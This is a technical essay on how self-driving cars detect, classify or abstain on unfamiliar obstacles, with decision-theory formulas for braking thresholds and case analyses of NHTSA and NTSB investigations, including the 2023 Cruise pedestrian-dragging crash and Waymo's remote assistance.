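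Thin objects cause the opposite problem because lidar beams can miss them. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) calculates that a farm robot's lidar was certain to hit a reflective strip 5 cm wide only within about 3.6 metres. In tests on people wearing such strips, detection became less reliable beyond that distance. A chain like those in Waymo's recall can be even thinner. At 20 metres, beams separated vertically by 0.2° are 7 cm apart, so much of a chain 1 cm thick can hang between them. Requiring fewer points to mark a cell would detect more chains but also more raindrops.

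If a ladder sticks out behind a truck, a flat grid that covers only the space near the road surface would mark the area under the ladder as free, even though the ladder is level with the windscreen of the vehicle behind. A three-dimensional grid can represent the gap correctly, but it still needs sensor returns from the end of the ladder.

Still water reflects much of the laser light away from the car, which can look like missing data. Any points that return from its surface form a flat area that can look like road. The planner cannot determine from either pattern whether a flooded lane is safe to cross.

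A person standing still and a post can fill the same cells, but the person may step into the road while the post will stay where it is. A car that slowed for every upright object as it would for a person would crawl past rows of bollards, so the planner benefits from a label for objects that might be people, even if it needs nothing more exact.

### Do end-to-end models escape the problem?

An end-to-end driving model uses one neural network to turn sensor data into a path or driving commands. Developers commonly train it to imitate recorded driving. The model needs no explicit list of object classes to plan a path. If its training data shows drivers steering around many kinds of debris, it might learn to avoid obstacles in general, or it might learn to react only to the kinds that appeared in training.

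The most direct evidence comes from *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), which tested seven learned driving models on 100 pairs of short routes in CARLA, a widely used simulator. Both routes in a pair had the same location and traffic, but one contained a familiar situation and the other an altered version, such as an animal in place of a pedestrian. The models' success rate was on average 22.8% lower on the altered routes.

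The four strongest models coped fairly well when an unfamiliar object required them only to slow down or stop. Their combined score for driving quality and success fell by an average of 7.2% in these tests. This is evidence of generalisation, but the details suggest it was limited. Without being given a rule about legs, two of the models responded correctly more often to animals with long, humanlike legs, such as deer and zebras, and often misidentified or ignored pigs and crocodiles.

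Steering around unfamiliar obstacles was much harder. The four models scored between 11 and 23 out of 100 when large new objects blocked their lane. One of them, TransFuser++, uses cameras and lidar. The obstacle was plainly visible in its lidar data, but the model neither detected an object nor steered away. The steering tests were difficult even with familiar obstacles, so novelty does not fully explain the low scores.

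Removing the main warning sign from a construction site reduced TransFuser++'s score from 33 to zero. Another model, PlanT 2.0, received the exact positions of objects from the simulator, so it did not need to detect them. Its score fell from 100 to zero when Gerstenecker and colleagues removed the traffic cones but left the large warning sign in place. Both models had apparently learned to change lanes in response to particular objects, but not the more general rule that a blocked lane is impassable. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (2024) reports a related failure, in which TransFuser++ failed to return to its lane once the cones left the camera's view, although the lidar still detected them.

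The Fail2Drive results may not apply to commercial models. CARLA offers far less variety than a fleet driving on real roads, and more varied training might teach a model to treat more kinds of objects as obstacles. The benchmark is also only partly a test of driving without object classes, because several of the tested models detect objects as a side task and PlanT 2.0 works from a list of objects. SimLingo builds on a vision-language model, yet it lost 23% of its combined score on the altered routes, so broad training on images and text was not enough by itself.

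A rule-based planner with perfect information from the simulator lost only 1.7%, so a vehicle could complete the routes. The comparison is not fair, though, because the researchers had extended the planner to handle these scenarios and it did not have to interpret sensor data.

On present evidence, a model without a class list still relies on categories, and they are harder to inspect. An engineer can see that a list lacks animals, but needs an experiment to find out that a model relies on traffic cones. A separate geometric check could still catch some of the resulting errors. In one Fail2Drive scenario, a wall blocked the road, usually with a photograph of a road printed on it. The four strongest models, including the one with lidar, all fell from nearly perfect scores to zero, even though the lidar points from such a wall form an upright surface right across the lane.

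## When should a system decline to classify?

A car that can brake for occupied space does not need a name for everything on the road, so its classifier can sometimes abstain, or withhold a label. The classifier can compare a softmax, energy or distance score with a threshold, but these scores do not determine where the threshold should be. That depends on the consequences of a wrong label and of a missing one.

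### Chow's rule

The basic rule dates from a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. Suppose a wrong label costs 1, a correct label costs nothing and abstaining costs d. If the most likely class has probability p, the expected cost of giving its label is

(1 − p) × 1 + p × 0 = 1 − p

The classifier should therefore give the label when 1 − p ≤ d, which means

p ≥ 1 − d

If the penalty is 1 for a wrong classification and d = 0.1 for abstaining, the system should classify an object only when its most likely category has a probability of at least 0.9. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of classes and lets the penalty for abstaining vary between inputs. A developer could set a low penalty for a distant object, which the car will observe again, and a high one for an object just ahead.

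Chow's rule does not need exact probabilities. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a rejection cost of 0.2, it only matters whether the probability is above 0.8, so 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But Chow assumed that the true probabilities were available. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites work by Fumera and colleagues showing that the rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors.

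An unknown object causes this kind of error. In the earlier softmax example, an image that matched every class badly still got a probability of 0.94 for "car". With d = 0.1, Chow's rule accepts the label, because the expected loss of 0.06 is less than 0.1. If the object is a kangaroo and the taxonomy has no class for it, the label is certainly wrong, and the actual loss is 1.

The mistake lies in what the 0.94 refers to. It is the probability of "car" on the assumption that the object belongs to one of the listed classes. If u is the probability that it belongs to none of them, then

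P(car) = 0.94 × (1 − u)

This falls below 0.9 once u, the chance that the object is unknown, exceeds about 4.3%. Even a small u should therefore make the classifier abstain, but softmax does not estimate u.

### Trading coverage for accuracy

Developers often cannot put a figure on d, so researchers test a range of thresholds instead. In selective classification, a model labels the inputs it is most confident about and abstains on the rest. Coverage is the share of inputs it labels, and selective risk is the share of those labels that are wrong. Suppose a classifier ranks five objects by confidence, and its third and fifth labels are wrong:

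| Objects labelled | Coverage | Wrong labels | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 60% | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 80% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 100% | 2 | 40% |

The risk-coverage curve plots the last column against the second. *ShiftGuard* (2026) summarises such a curve by averaging the risks, which gives 0.197 here. A classifier that ranked the two wrong labels last would average 0.13. Both classifiers label three of the five objects correctly, so the difference comes only from how well they rank their labels.

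Making a classifier's probabilities more realistic does not necessarily improve its ranking of predictions by confidence. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) tested temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant. This brought the probabilities closer to the observed accuracy but did not close the gap between the classifier and an ideal selective one. With only two classes, temperature scaling cannot close the gap, because dividing by a constant leaves the order of the confidence scores unchanged.

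The gap also grew as the test data became less like the training data, and the classifiers became "over-confidently wrong". A threshold that gives an acceptable error rate in Phoenix may therefore let through more wrong labels in a snowy city. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) found that few studies had examined selective classification under such shifts, so there is little evidence of how many more.

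### Hard known objects and unknown ones

Open-set tests penalize a classifier for rejecting a blurred figure that could be a pedestrian or a cyclist, even if the classifier would have mislabeled it. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) instead sets the goal of accepting known objects that the classifier labels correctly and rejecting everything else.

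Detecting unfamiliar inputs differs from detecting classification errors, even when the detector is perfect. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs across 27 datasets, and the classifier still made errors on familiar ones. The detector also rejected many inputs that the classifier had labelled correctly when those inputs were unfamiliar for some reason other than a new class.

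Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, derived the best possible rule for rejecting both hard known objects and unknown ones. The classifier should abstain when

(1 − c_in − c_out) × (1 − p) + c_out × r > c_in

Here c_in is the penalty for rejecting a known object, c_out is the penalty for accepting an unknown one, and 1 − c_in − c_out is the penalty for mislabelling a known one. The penalties also reflect how common unknown objects are. The ratio r compares how typical the image is of unknown objects with how typical it is of known ones. If c_out is zero, the formula reduces to Chow's rule.

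Suppose c_in is 0.1, c_out is 0.4 and p is 0.94. The first term is then 0.5 × 0.06 = 0.03. If the image is ten times as typical of known objects as of unknown ones, r is 0.1 and the total is 0.07, so the classifier accepts the label. If the image is equally typical of both, r is 1 and the total is 0.43, so the classifier abstains, although the softmax value is the same.

Narasimhan and colleagues also proved that a plain softmax threshold can fail completely. For example, two images might each fit car, cyclist and pedestrian equally well, but the first has a 1% chance of showing an unknown object and the second has a 97% chance. Softmax gives each known class a probability of one third for both images, so no threshold can separate them.

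The ideal rule can reject a softmax value for being too high rather than too low, with a limit that varies from image to image. If the true probability of "car" is 0.47 and its softmax value is 0.94, the value is doubled because half of the total probability belongs to classes outside the list. Such inflation is a warning sign, but a developer would have to know the true probability to detect it.

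The software has to estimate r without knowing what the unknown objects will look like. Narasimhan and colleagues used an existing unfamiliarity score in its place and tested the result with a classifier trained on ImageNet. Half the test images were unknown, and accepting one counted three times as much as mislabelling a known image. Compared with a softmax threshold, one version of their method reduced the area under the risk-coverage curve for five of eight collections of unknown images, from 0.241 to 0.145 in the best case. The area increased for the other three, including from 0.220 to 0.252 for textures.

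Training on a mixture of known and unknown images often worked best when the unknown images in training and testing came from the same source. When the sources differed, versions trained only on known images often did better. A fleet could gather such a mixture from its own recordings, but the next strange object may not resemble the earlier ones.

A simpler approach uses two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the object is known and one for whether its label is right. Li, Sha and colleagues tested many pairs of scores in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026). On ImageNet, using a Mahalanobis distance alongside the softmax value reduced the area from 0.098 to 0.077 when the unknown classes were unlike the known ones, but only from 0.241 to 0.226 when they were similar. These figures overstate the benefit because they use the best pair of thresholds for the test images,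 and a second threshold chosen this way can never make the result worse.

Choosing thresholds in advance is harder. In another experiment, Li, Sha and colleagues chose them using one set of unknown photographs and then tested them on handwritten digits. They measured the results with F1, a scale from 0 to 100 that combines the share of accepted labels that are correct with the share of known images that get a correct label. The pair of thresholds scored 26.0, slightly better than a single threshold chosen the same way. The best possible pair for the digits would have scored 31.9, and even the best single threshold 30.3. Choosing the right threshold therefore mattered more than using two instead of one, and the right choice depended on unknown objects the developer had not yet seen.

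### Declining to label is different from declining to act

Much of the research on abstention assumes that someone else can take over the decision, such as a doctor who examines a scan the software could not classify. A moving car can't wait for someone to do this. If its classifier abstains and the planner does nothing, the effect is the same as choosing to continue at the same speed.

The planner therefore needs a rule of its own. Let p now be the probability that something the car must not hit is in its path. Let C_false be the cost of braking needlessly and C_miss the cost of failing to brake for a real obstacle. Braking has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, and carrying on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Braking is better when

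p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If missing an obstacle does 1,000 times as much harm as braking needlessly, the system should brake when the probability of an obstacle exceeds 1/1,001, or about 0.1%. This assumes that braking in time prevents all the harm from a collision. If it would prevent only half, the threshold rises to about 0.2%.

This rule and Chow's can lead to opposite decisions about the same object. A classifier that is evenly split between "pedestrian" and "cyclist" should withhold the label, but the planner should brake if the object is in the car's path. If the classifier instead gives "plastic bag" a probability of 0.94 and d = 0.1, it should accept the label. But if the remaining 6% represents things the car must not hit, the risk is 60 times the braking threshold. A planner that receives only the winning label cannot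 detect that risk. It also needs the other probabilities and the object's position, size and speed.

### Why most alerts are wrong

A low braking threshold makes false alarms a serious problem, because unknown objects are rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), a study of software that detects AI-generated images, gives the standard formula for the share of alerts that are correct:

precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false-alarm rate]

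where π is the share of inputs that really are of the kind sought. Suppose one object in 10,000 is unknown, and a detector catches 95% of unknown objects while wrongly flagging 5% of known ones. Among a million objects, 100 are unknown and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 49,995 of the 999,900 known objects. Only 95 of its 50,090 alerts are correct, or about 0.2%.

For half the alerts to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%. Software that looks for intruders on computer networks has the same problem, which Stefan Axelsson described in 2000 as the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022) argues in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still does not appreciate how low the false-alarm rate must be.

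A good result on a test set full of unusual objects is therefore a poor guide to precision on the road. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) gives a measured example from another field. In two data sets where the target events were common, an average of 95.5% of a detector's alerts were correct. In a third, where the target events made up 10.5% of cases, only 18.3% of its alerts were correct, close to the 17.7% the formula had predicted.

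If failing to brake for a dangerous object is 1,000 times as bad as braking needlessly, the car should brake when the chance of danger is above 0.1%. In the example, an alert has a 0.2% chance of being a real unknown object, which would be enough to brake every time if all unknown objects were dangerous. But many are harmless or out of the way. If one in ten is in the car's path and dangerous to hit, the chance of danger is only 0.02%, and the car should wait for better evidence.

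A detector can also ignore differences that do not affect the task. *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) describes one that responds to changes in a robot's performance. When the researchers changed the surroundings without affecting the task, the detector raised an alert only 0.1% of the time, while softmax and logit thresholds reacted to the change. In a car, however, poor performance may become measurable only after something has started to go wrong.

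### More frames and gentler responses

A car observes most objects many times. Each flag from the detector in the example is 19 times as likely for an unknown object as for a known one (0.95 ÷ 0.05). If errors in successive frames are independent, every further flag multiplies the odds by 19:

| Consecutive frames flagged | Probability that the object is unknown |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.19% |
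| 2 | 3.5% |
| 3 | 41% |
| 4 | 93% |

At ten frames per second, four frames take 0.4 seconds, in which a car at 45 mph travels about 8 metres. Requiring four flags in a row would lower recall to 81%, but the software could instead require flags in any four out of five frames. It would then catch 98% of unknown objects, and about 77% of its alerts would be correct.

Errors are seldom independent from frame to frame. An oddly shaped bin may look unfamiliar in every frame, so more frames of it add little evidence. If the detector persistently flags just 1% of known objects, waiting longer won't raise the share of correct alerts above about 1%. A new viewpoint or a different sensor helps more than additional frames from the same viewpoint.

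The car also has choices between full braking and doing nothing. Suppose that slowing gently for no reason costs a hundredth as much as braking hard for no reason, and that it prevents a tenth of the harm if the obstacle is real. With a needless hard stop costing 1 and a missed obstacle costing 1,000, the threshold for slowing gently is

0.01 / (0.01 + 100) ≈ 0.01%

This is a tenth of the threshold for hard braking. Gentle slowing also makes a later decision easier. A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs about 29 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 m/s². If it first brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, it then needs only about 23 metres, and its sensors record ten more frames during that second.

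### Needless braking on the road

The largest body of evidence about needless braking concerns Tesla. On 16 February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into what drivers called phantom braking in 2021 and 2022 Model 3 and Model Y cars. The cars had slowed suddenly with nothing ahead of them while using adaptive cruise control or one of Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance systems. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022) counted 354 complaints and no crashes.

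NHTSA closed the investigation on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action from Tesla. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 vehicles and about 25,900 incidents, almost all from Tesla's own records, and it still identifies no collisions. Cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds at highway speed, often on sunny roads with shadows. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking. Some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone.

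Tesla changed its software in February and March 2022, and reports eventually fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026. The software changes may explain much of the fall, but complaint numbers are unreliable, and NHTSA noted that they had risen with publicity. The agency closed the case, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but said this was not a finding that no defect existed.

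By a rough calculation, a car that loses 15 mph over two seconds ends up about 7 metres closer to a following car that has not reacted. A driver who keeps a two-second gap at 70 mph is more than 60 metres behind, which may explain why nobody crashed. Unlike a robotaxi, the Teslas also had drivers who could cut the braking short.

Harder braking has hurt people. Honda's automatic emergency braking sometimes activated with no apparent obstacle ahead, and in April 2024 NHTSA upgraded its investigation of CR-V and Accord models. It had identified 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that might be related. CBT News reported that the investigation covered about 3 million vehicles. Honda suggested that some customers had misunderstood the system's limits. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a second investigation, which covers about 295,000 Insight and Passport vehicles.

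NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) reports 7,632 hard-braking events in Cruise's fleet. The events were selected by measures such as the rate of deceleration, regardless of whether the braking was justified. The agency determined that Cruise's cars contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Cruise issued a recall in August 2024 but disagreed that one was needed. In recall papers NHTSA published, the company said its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human drivers did.

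The Zoox investigation was smaller but had a similar pattern. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) attributes four collisions partly to hard braking by the company's vehicles. All four involved vulnerable road users, and three caused injuries. According to NHTSA's recall notice, a motorcyclist approaching quickly from behind or a cyclist entering a nearby crosswalk could trigger the braking. Motorcyclists and cyclists are ordinary classes, so the vehicles probably failed to predict correctly where they would go. None of these investigations reports how often an unknown object caused the braking, but they do give some idea of the harm a needless stop can cause.

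### How many false alarms are worth accepting?

Cruise's figures allow a very rough check on the cost ratio. Four injury crashes in 7,632 hard-braking events is about one in 1,900. Counting only injury crashes, if every missed obstacle injured someone, the cost ratio would be about 1 to 1,900, and the car should brake when the probability of an obstacle reaches about 0.05%. If only one in ten did, the ratio would be about 1 to 190 and the threshold about 0.5%. Many of the braking events were probably justified, so this calculation may understate the danger of needless braking. The figures also come from a robotaxi fleet and may not apply to a car on a freeway.

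Even with that uncertainty, the threshold stays far below the 90% confidence that Chow's rule required for a label in the example. This low threshold and Tesla's thousands of incidents without a crash both favour tolerating many false alarms. Of the systems described earlier, Uber's suppressed braking for one second, and Ford's suppressed it for stationary vehicles when the car was travelling at high speed. Both followed fixed rules that applied however strong the evidence of an obstacle was, which is hard to justify when the obstacle may be a person.

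One reason to suppress alarms is that needless braking endangers the people behind the car, especially cyclists and motorcyclists, who are much more exposed than the passengers the braking is supposed to protect. Even a small risk from each alarm adds up if a detector flags 5% of everything it encounters. Another reason is that people may stop using a system that brakes for shadows, and then lose its protection against real obstacles.

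These objections apply mainly to hard braking. A system can respond gently to many weak alerts and require more evidence before it brakes hard, especially when someone is close behind. If a motorcyclist close behind makes needless braking ten times as harmful, the threshold in the 1-to-1,000 example rises from 0.1% to about 1%. A planner can make this adjustment without identifying the object ahead, because it only has to measure the gap to the motorcycle.

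## What should a vehicle do after it meets something it cannot identify?

After braking for an object it cannot identify, a car must stay where it is, drive on, pull over or ask a person for help. Its software may have to choose without knowing what the car has stopped for or hit. Cruise's software made the wrong choice in San Francisco on 2 October 2023, when one of the company's driverless cars ran over a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

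Cruise's *Informational Filing Concerning Public Release of Quinn Emanuel Investigation Report* (2024) contains an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, combined their evidence into a single timeline. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), he advises readers to assume that both reports present Cruise as favorably as possible. Cruise commissioned both reports and blacked out much of Exponent's, including the number of cameras on the car, as Smith points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*. Koopman had no independent data, so any gaps in the reports carry over into his timeline.

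### From a tracked pedestrian to "occupied space"

At about 9:29 pm, the Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side at a green light, with the Cruise car on the right. On the far side of the intersection, a woman was crossing against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She cleared the Cruise car's lane, then paused in front of the Nissan.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Cruise car's speed (mph) | Event |
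|---|---|---|
| −4.7 | 15.0 | The pedestrian pauses in the Nissan's lane |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | 17.6 | The software first loses her track; tracking and classification become intermittent |
| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead |
| −0.3 | About 19 | The software classifies her as a pedestrian for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | The software detects occupied space ahead and commands braking and steering |
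| 0 | 18.6 | The front bumper hits her; the software records a side impact |
| 0.23 | Slowing | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | 0 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | 0 | The car sets off again to pull over, and reaches 7.7 mph |
| 5.8 | Moving | The software detects a mismatch in wheel rotation and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | 0 | The car comes to its final stop |

The software had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her. After that it could not reliably classify or locate her, but it still detected something filling the lane and braked. Koopman attributes the braking to a presumption that an unidentified obstacle might be a vulnerable road user. Exponent describes the presumption more narrowly, as part of the rules for responding to a collision. Those rules treated anything other than a motor vehicle or a similarly large object as a vulnerable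 road user, whether or not the software had classified it.

In either version, this default was much better than the static "other" in Uber's software, because the car braked even without a label. It helped less than it could have, since the car slowed by only 0.5 mph before the impact. Most of the benefit came afterwards, when the car kept braking and stopped within two seconds.

### Could the car have stopped in time?

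Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided the woman if the software had commanded braking at least 0.78 seconds before the impact. She landed in the lane at that moment, so Koopman is right that a stop was physically possible, but a system that waits for an object to enter its lane would have had no time to interpret what had happened.

The Nissan's collision gave a much earlier warning. Adding up the recorded speeds puts the Cruise car about 23 metres from the point of impact at that moment, travelling at 7.9 metres per second. If the software had taken half a second to react and then braked gently, at 2 m/s²,

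distance during the delay = 7.9 × 0.5 ≈ 4 metres

distance while braking = 7.9² / (2 × 2) ≈ 16 metres

The car would have stopped about 3 metres short. These figures are hard to reconcile with Exponent's conclusion that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even if the software had reacted when the Nissan crashed. The conclusion is more convincing for a human driver, who would typically need two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night.

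Before the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car's software had also predicted paths for the two that were consistent with a collision. It had made these predictions by 4.8 seconds before the Cruise car itself hit her, but the planner checked them only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own path.

Koopman also criticises the car for speeding up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane. It sped up because its software predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. California law requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the person's safety. Under that wording, it is debatable whether the car broke the law. A lower speed would have given the software more time to deal with what followed.

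### How pulling over became the wrong response

A minimal risk condition is the stable, stopped state that an automated driving system tries to bring a vehicle to when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Cruise wanted its cars to reach this state away from moving traffic where possible, so they pulled over after many collisions, but they stopped in place after the most serious ones.

The choice depended partly on where the car had been hit. Cruise's software classified impacts as front, rear, left side or right side, using the object's track from just before the collision. The woman was lying so close to the front of the car that its bodywork hid most of her from the lidar, which detected only a raised leg bent towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the car, so the software recorded a side impact. It ranked side impacts as less severe than frontal ones and therefore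 ordered the car to pull over.

The car was already in the outermost lane, where it could have stayed, but the map mislabeled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the location. With a correct map, the car would probably have remained still despite the error about the impact.

While the car was moving, its left wide-angle camera captured the woman's feet and lower legs. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. The car stopped because its left rear wheel was rotating differently from the others, which the software treated as a loss of driving ability. According to Koopman's reading of the Quinn Emanuel report, the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

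The four impact locations were also a list of classes, and the software had to choose one. Exponent's published description includes no category for a person under the car, or for an impact whose location is uncertain. The presumption about unidentified objects made the software treat the woman as a possible person, whatever her label, but the response still depended on which side of the car the software placed her. A cautious rule for unknown objects can therefore fail if a later stage has no equivalent rule for unknown situations.

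Cruise's fault scale had a similar gap because it measured only how well the car could still drive. It ran from a minor fault, which would let the car finish its shift, to a total loss of the main driving system, which would make it stop in its lane. A car in perfect working order with a person trapped underneath would rank as healthy, so Cruise needed to combine the scale with a measure of how much information the software had about the space around and beneath the car.

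Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 driving systems that might pull over after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground. The company said its software update would have kept the car stationary in the 2 October crash, but did not explain what it had changed. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) closed the federal investigation after Cruise shut down, so the update has no track record in driverless service.

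### Was the crash unforeseeable?

A car in the next lane hit a pedestrian, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. Cruise employees called the sequence "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical", and the company's chief executive described it as an extremely rare edge case. They had a point about the details, since few engineers would have written a test that included them.

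Koopman replies that a developer does not have to predict such details. A person who has just been hit a few feet away is probably still nearby when the software loses track of them, so the software should not plan as if they had gone. Koopman thinks an engineer's feeling that a scenario is unreasonable should never override methodical safety work, and that someone else's mistake does not excuse the car from responding sensibly.

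Rarity is also a weak reason for a large fleet to accept a defect. Cruise estimated that the defect could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet that drives four million miles a week, as Waymo's did in early 2026, would have one such collision every 2.5 to 25 weeks if it had the same defect.

A car that stopped every time it lost sight of a pedestrian would barely move, because pedestrians disappear behind vans and into doorways all the time. Requiring the car to stay stopped only after a collision would delay very little traffic. Of the 1,113 Cruise reports NHTSA counted that involved a conflict with a pedestrian, only five involved a collision.

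Koopman therefore has the stronger argument about what happened after the impact. The case is less clear for the seconds before it, because a car that braked for every odd event in a neighbouring lane would create other dangers. None of this shifts the blame for the first collision away from the human driver who hit the pedestrian and fled. Smith objects that the phrase "a driverless car dragged a pedestrian" leaves that driver out.

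### A range of responses

A car has several options between ignoring an unidentified object and calling for help. The table lists them roughly from least to most disruptive.

| Response | When it is safe | New hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the track | Almost always, because it takes up no road space | The car may wait for someone who has left, or rely on an outdated path |
| Widen the margin | The sensors have observed free space on the other side | The car may move towards a cyclist or oncoming traffic |
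| Slow down | Following traffic has room to react | A vehicle may hit the car from behind, with most danger to motorcyclists |
| Stop | Traffic is slow, or the object ahead may be a person | On a freeway, fast traffic may hit the stationary car |
| Stay stopped | Someone may be under or beside the car | The car may block an ambulance or strand its passengers in danger |
| Ask a remote human | The car can wait safely where it is | The answer may be late or wrong, or may never come |

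The software can keep tracking a person without knowing exactly where they are by enlarging the area where they might be as time passes. Someone last detected walking at 1.5 metres per second could be up to 3 metres away two seconds later. A person struck at the Nissan's speed could travel nearly 10 metres in one second, so the area would have included the Cruise car's lane.

The Cruise car widened its margin by moving to the right within its lane 4.6 seconds before the impact, possibly because of the pedestrian in the next lane, but it kept accelerating. A wider margin protects against a person who steps sideways, while slowing down also protects against movements that nobody predicted.

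Stopping is a poor default on a freeway. A driver approaching at 70 mph (31 metres per second) needs roughly 130 to 165 metres to stop, assuming Exponent's reaction time of two to three seconds and braking at 7 m/s². The two fatal Ford crashes described earlier show what can happen when an approaching vehicle does not brake at all. If a self-driving car has stopped for debris and its sensors detect a clear path to the shoulder, moving there is usually safer than waiting in the lane.

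After a possible collision with a person, the car should stay still until it has good evidence that nobody is underneath it or in its path. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), describes a crash in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old who had run out from between stationary vehicles. The car braked and stopped in its lane. A remote worker called 911 and only later gave the car directions to move to the kerb. The child had minor injuries and had walked to the kerb after the impact, so this was a much easier situation than Cruise's. But the car and the remote worker acted in the right order, which would also have protected a trapped child.

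A stationary car can still be in danger, such as on a railway crossing or next to a burning building. Software could let the car move when it recognises such a danger, but someone has to weigh that danger against the risk of injuring a trapped person, which is one reason to involve a human.

### Remote assistance as abstention

Asking for remote help is a form of abstention. Its downside grows the longer the car waits, and also depends on where the car is waiting.

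Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents do not drive its cars or watch them continuously. They answer specific questions, and the software may reject their advice. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. Signals between car and agent took a median of about 150 milliseconds for centres in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

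*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a survey of seven American companies by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, found average signal delays of 100 to 300 milliseconds and a worst case of 500 milliseconds at May Mobility. It treats these delays as a serious safety risk, which they would be for someone steering a moving car remotely, since a car at 45 mph covers 6 metres in 0.3 seconds. A car that has already stopped is almost unaffected by such a delay. The time an agent takes to become free and understand the scene matters more for a stopped car, and the signal delays don't include it. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles needed help.

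Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already moving again, because its software had waited only a twentieth of a second after it stopped. Koopman argues that a brief wait for remote help would have been justified, despite public pressure on robotaxi companies to stop blocking traffic.

The staff might not have understood what they were looking at. According to notes from Cruise's internal review, one of them described the pedestrian on the car's bonnet and the sound of bumps, although Quinn Emanuel could not verify this. Yet the remote centre initially reported a "minor collision". Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services; a bystander did. The car would therefore have needed to stay still until someone confirmed that it was safe to move, not just until someone answered.

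Remote staff can also give the wrong answer to a good question. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an empty Waymo car in Austin that stopped for a school bus on 12 January 2026. The software sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, though nobody was hurt.

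The companies told Markey's office that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin incident suggests a limit to that protection. Software can reject advice that conflicts with what it has clearly detected, such as an instruction to drive into a wall. However, it usually asks for help because it cannot interpret the scene, which is when it has the least basis for overruling a person. A developer could require stronger evidence for an answer that lets the car proceed than for one that keeps it waiting, perhaps by consulting a second agent, though that would make each request slower and more expensive.

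### When many cars ask at once

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and disabled many traffic lights. A few days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explained why some of the company's cars had blocked streets. Waymo had designed the cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes asked an agent to confirm that it was safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in these requests created a backlog.

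Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and more than 96% of these ended when the car drove on by itself. Ordinary congestion caused some of the stops, so dark signals caused fewer than the total. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but Waymo's figure is the number of stops, not cars.

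Waymo's response looks slower in the city's records than in the company's account. Waymo said its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals during the first hours, that requests surged at about 5 pm and that it suspended rides at about 5:55. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that firefighters arriving at the failed substation at about 2:20 pm had to move a Waymo car blocking traffic. Another Waymo car delayed an ambulance dispatched at 5:14 by 40 minutes. The city received the most reports between 6 and 8 pm, when new rides had stopped but Waymo cars were still on the streets.

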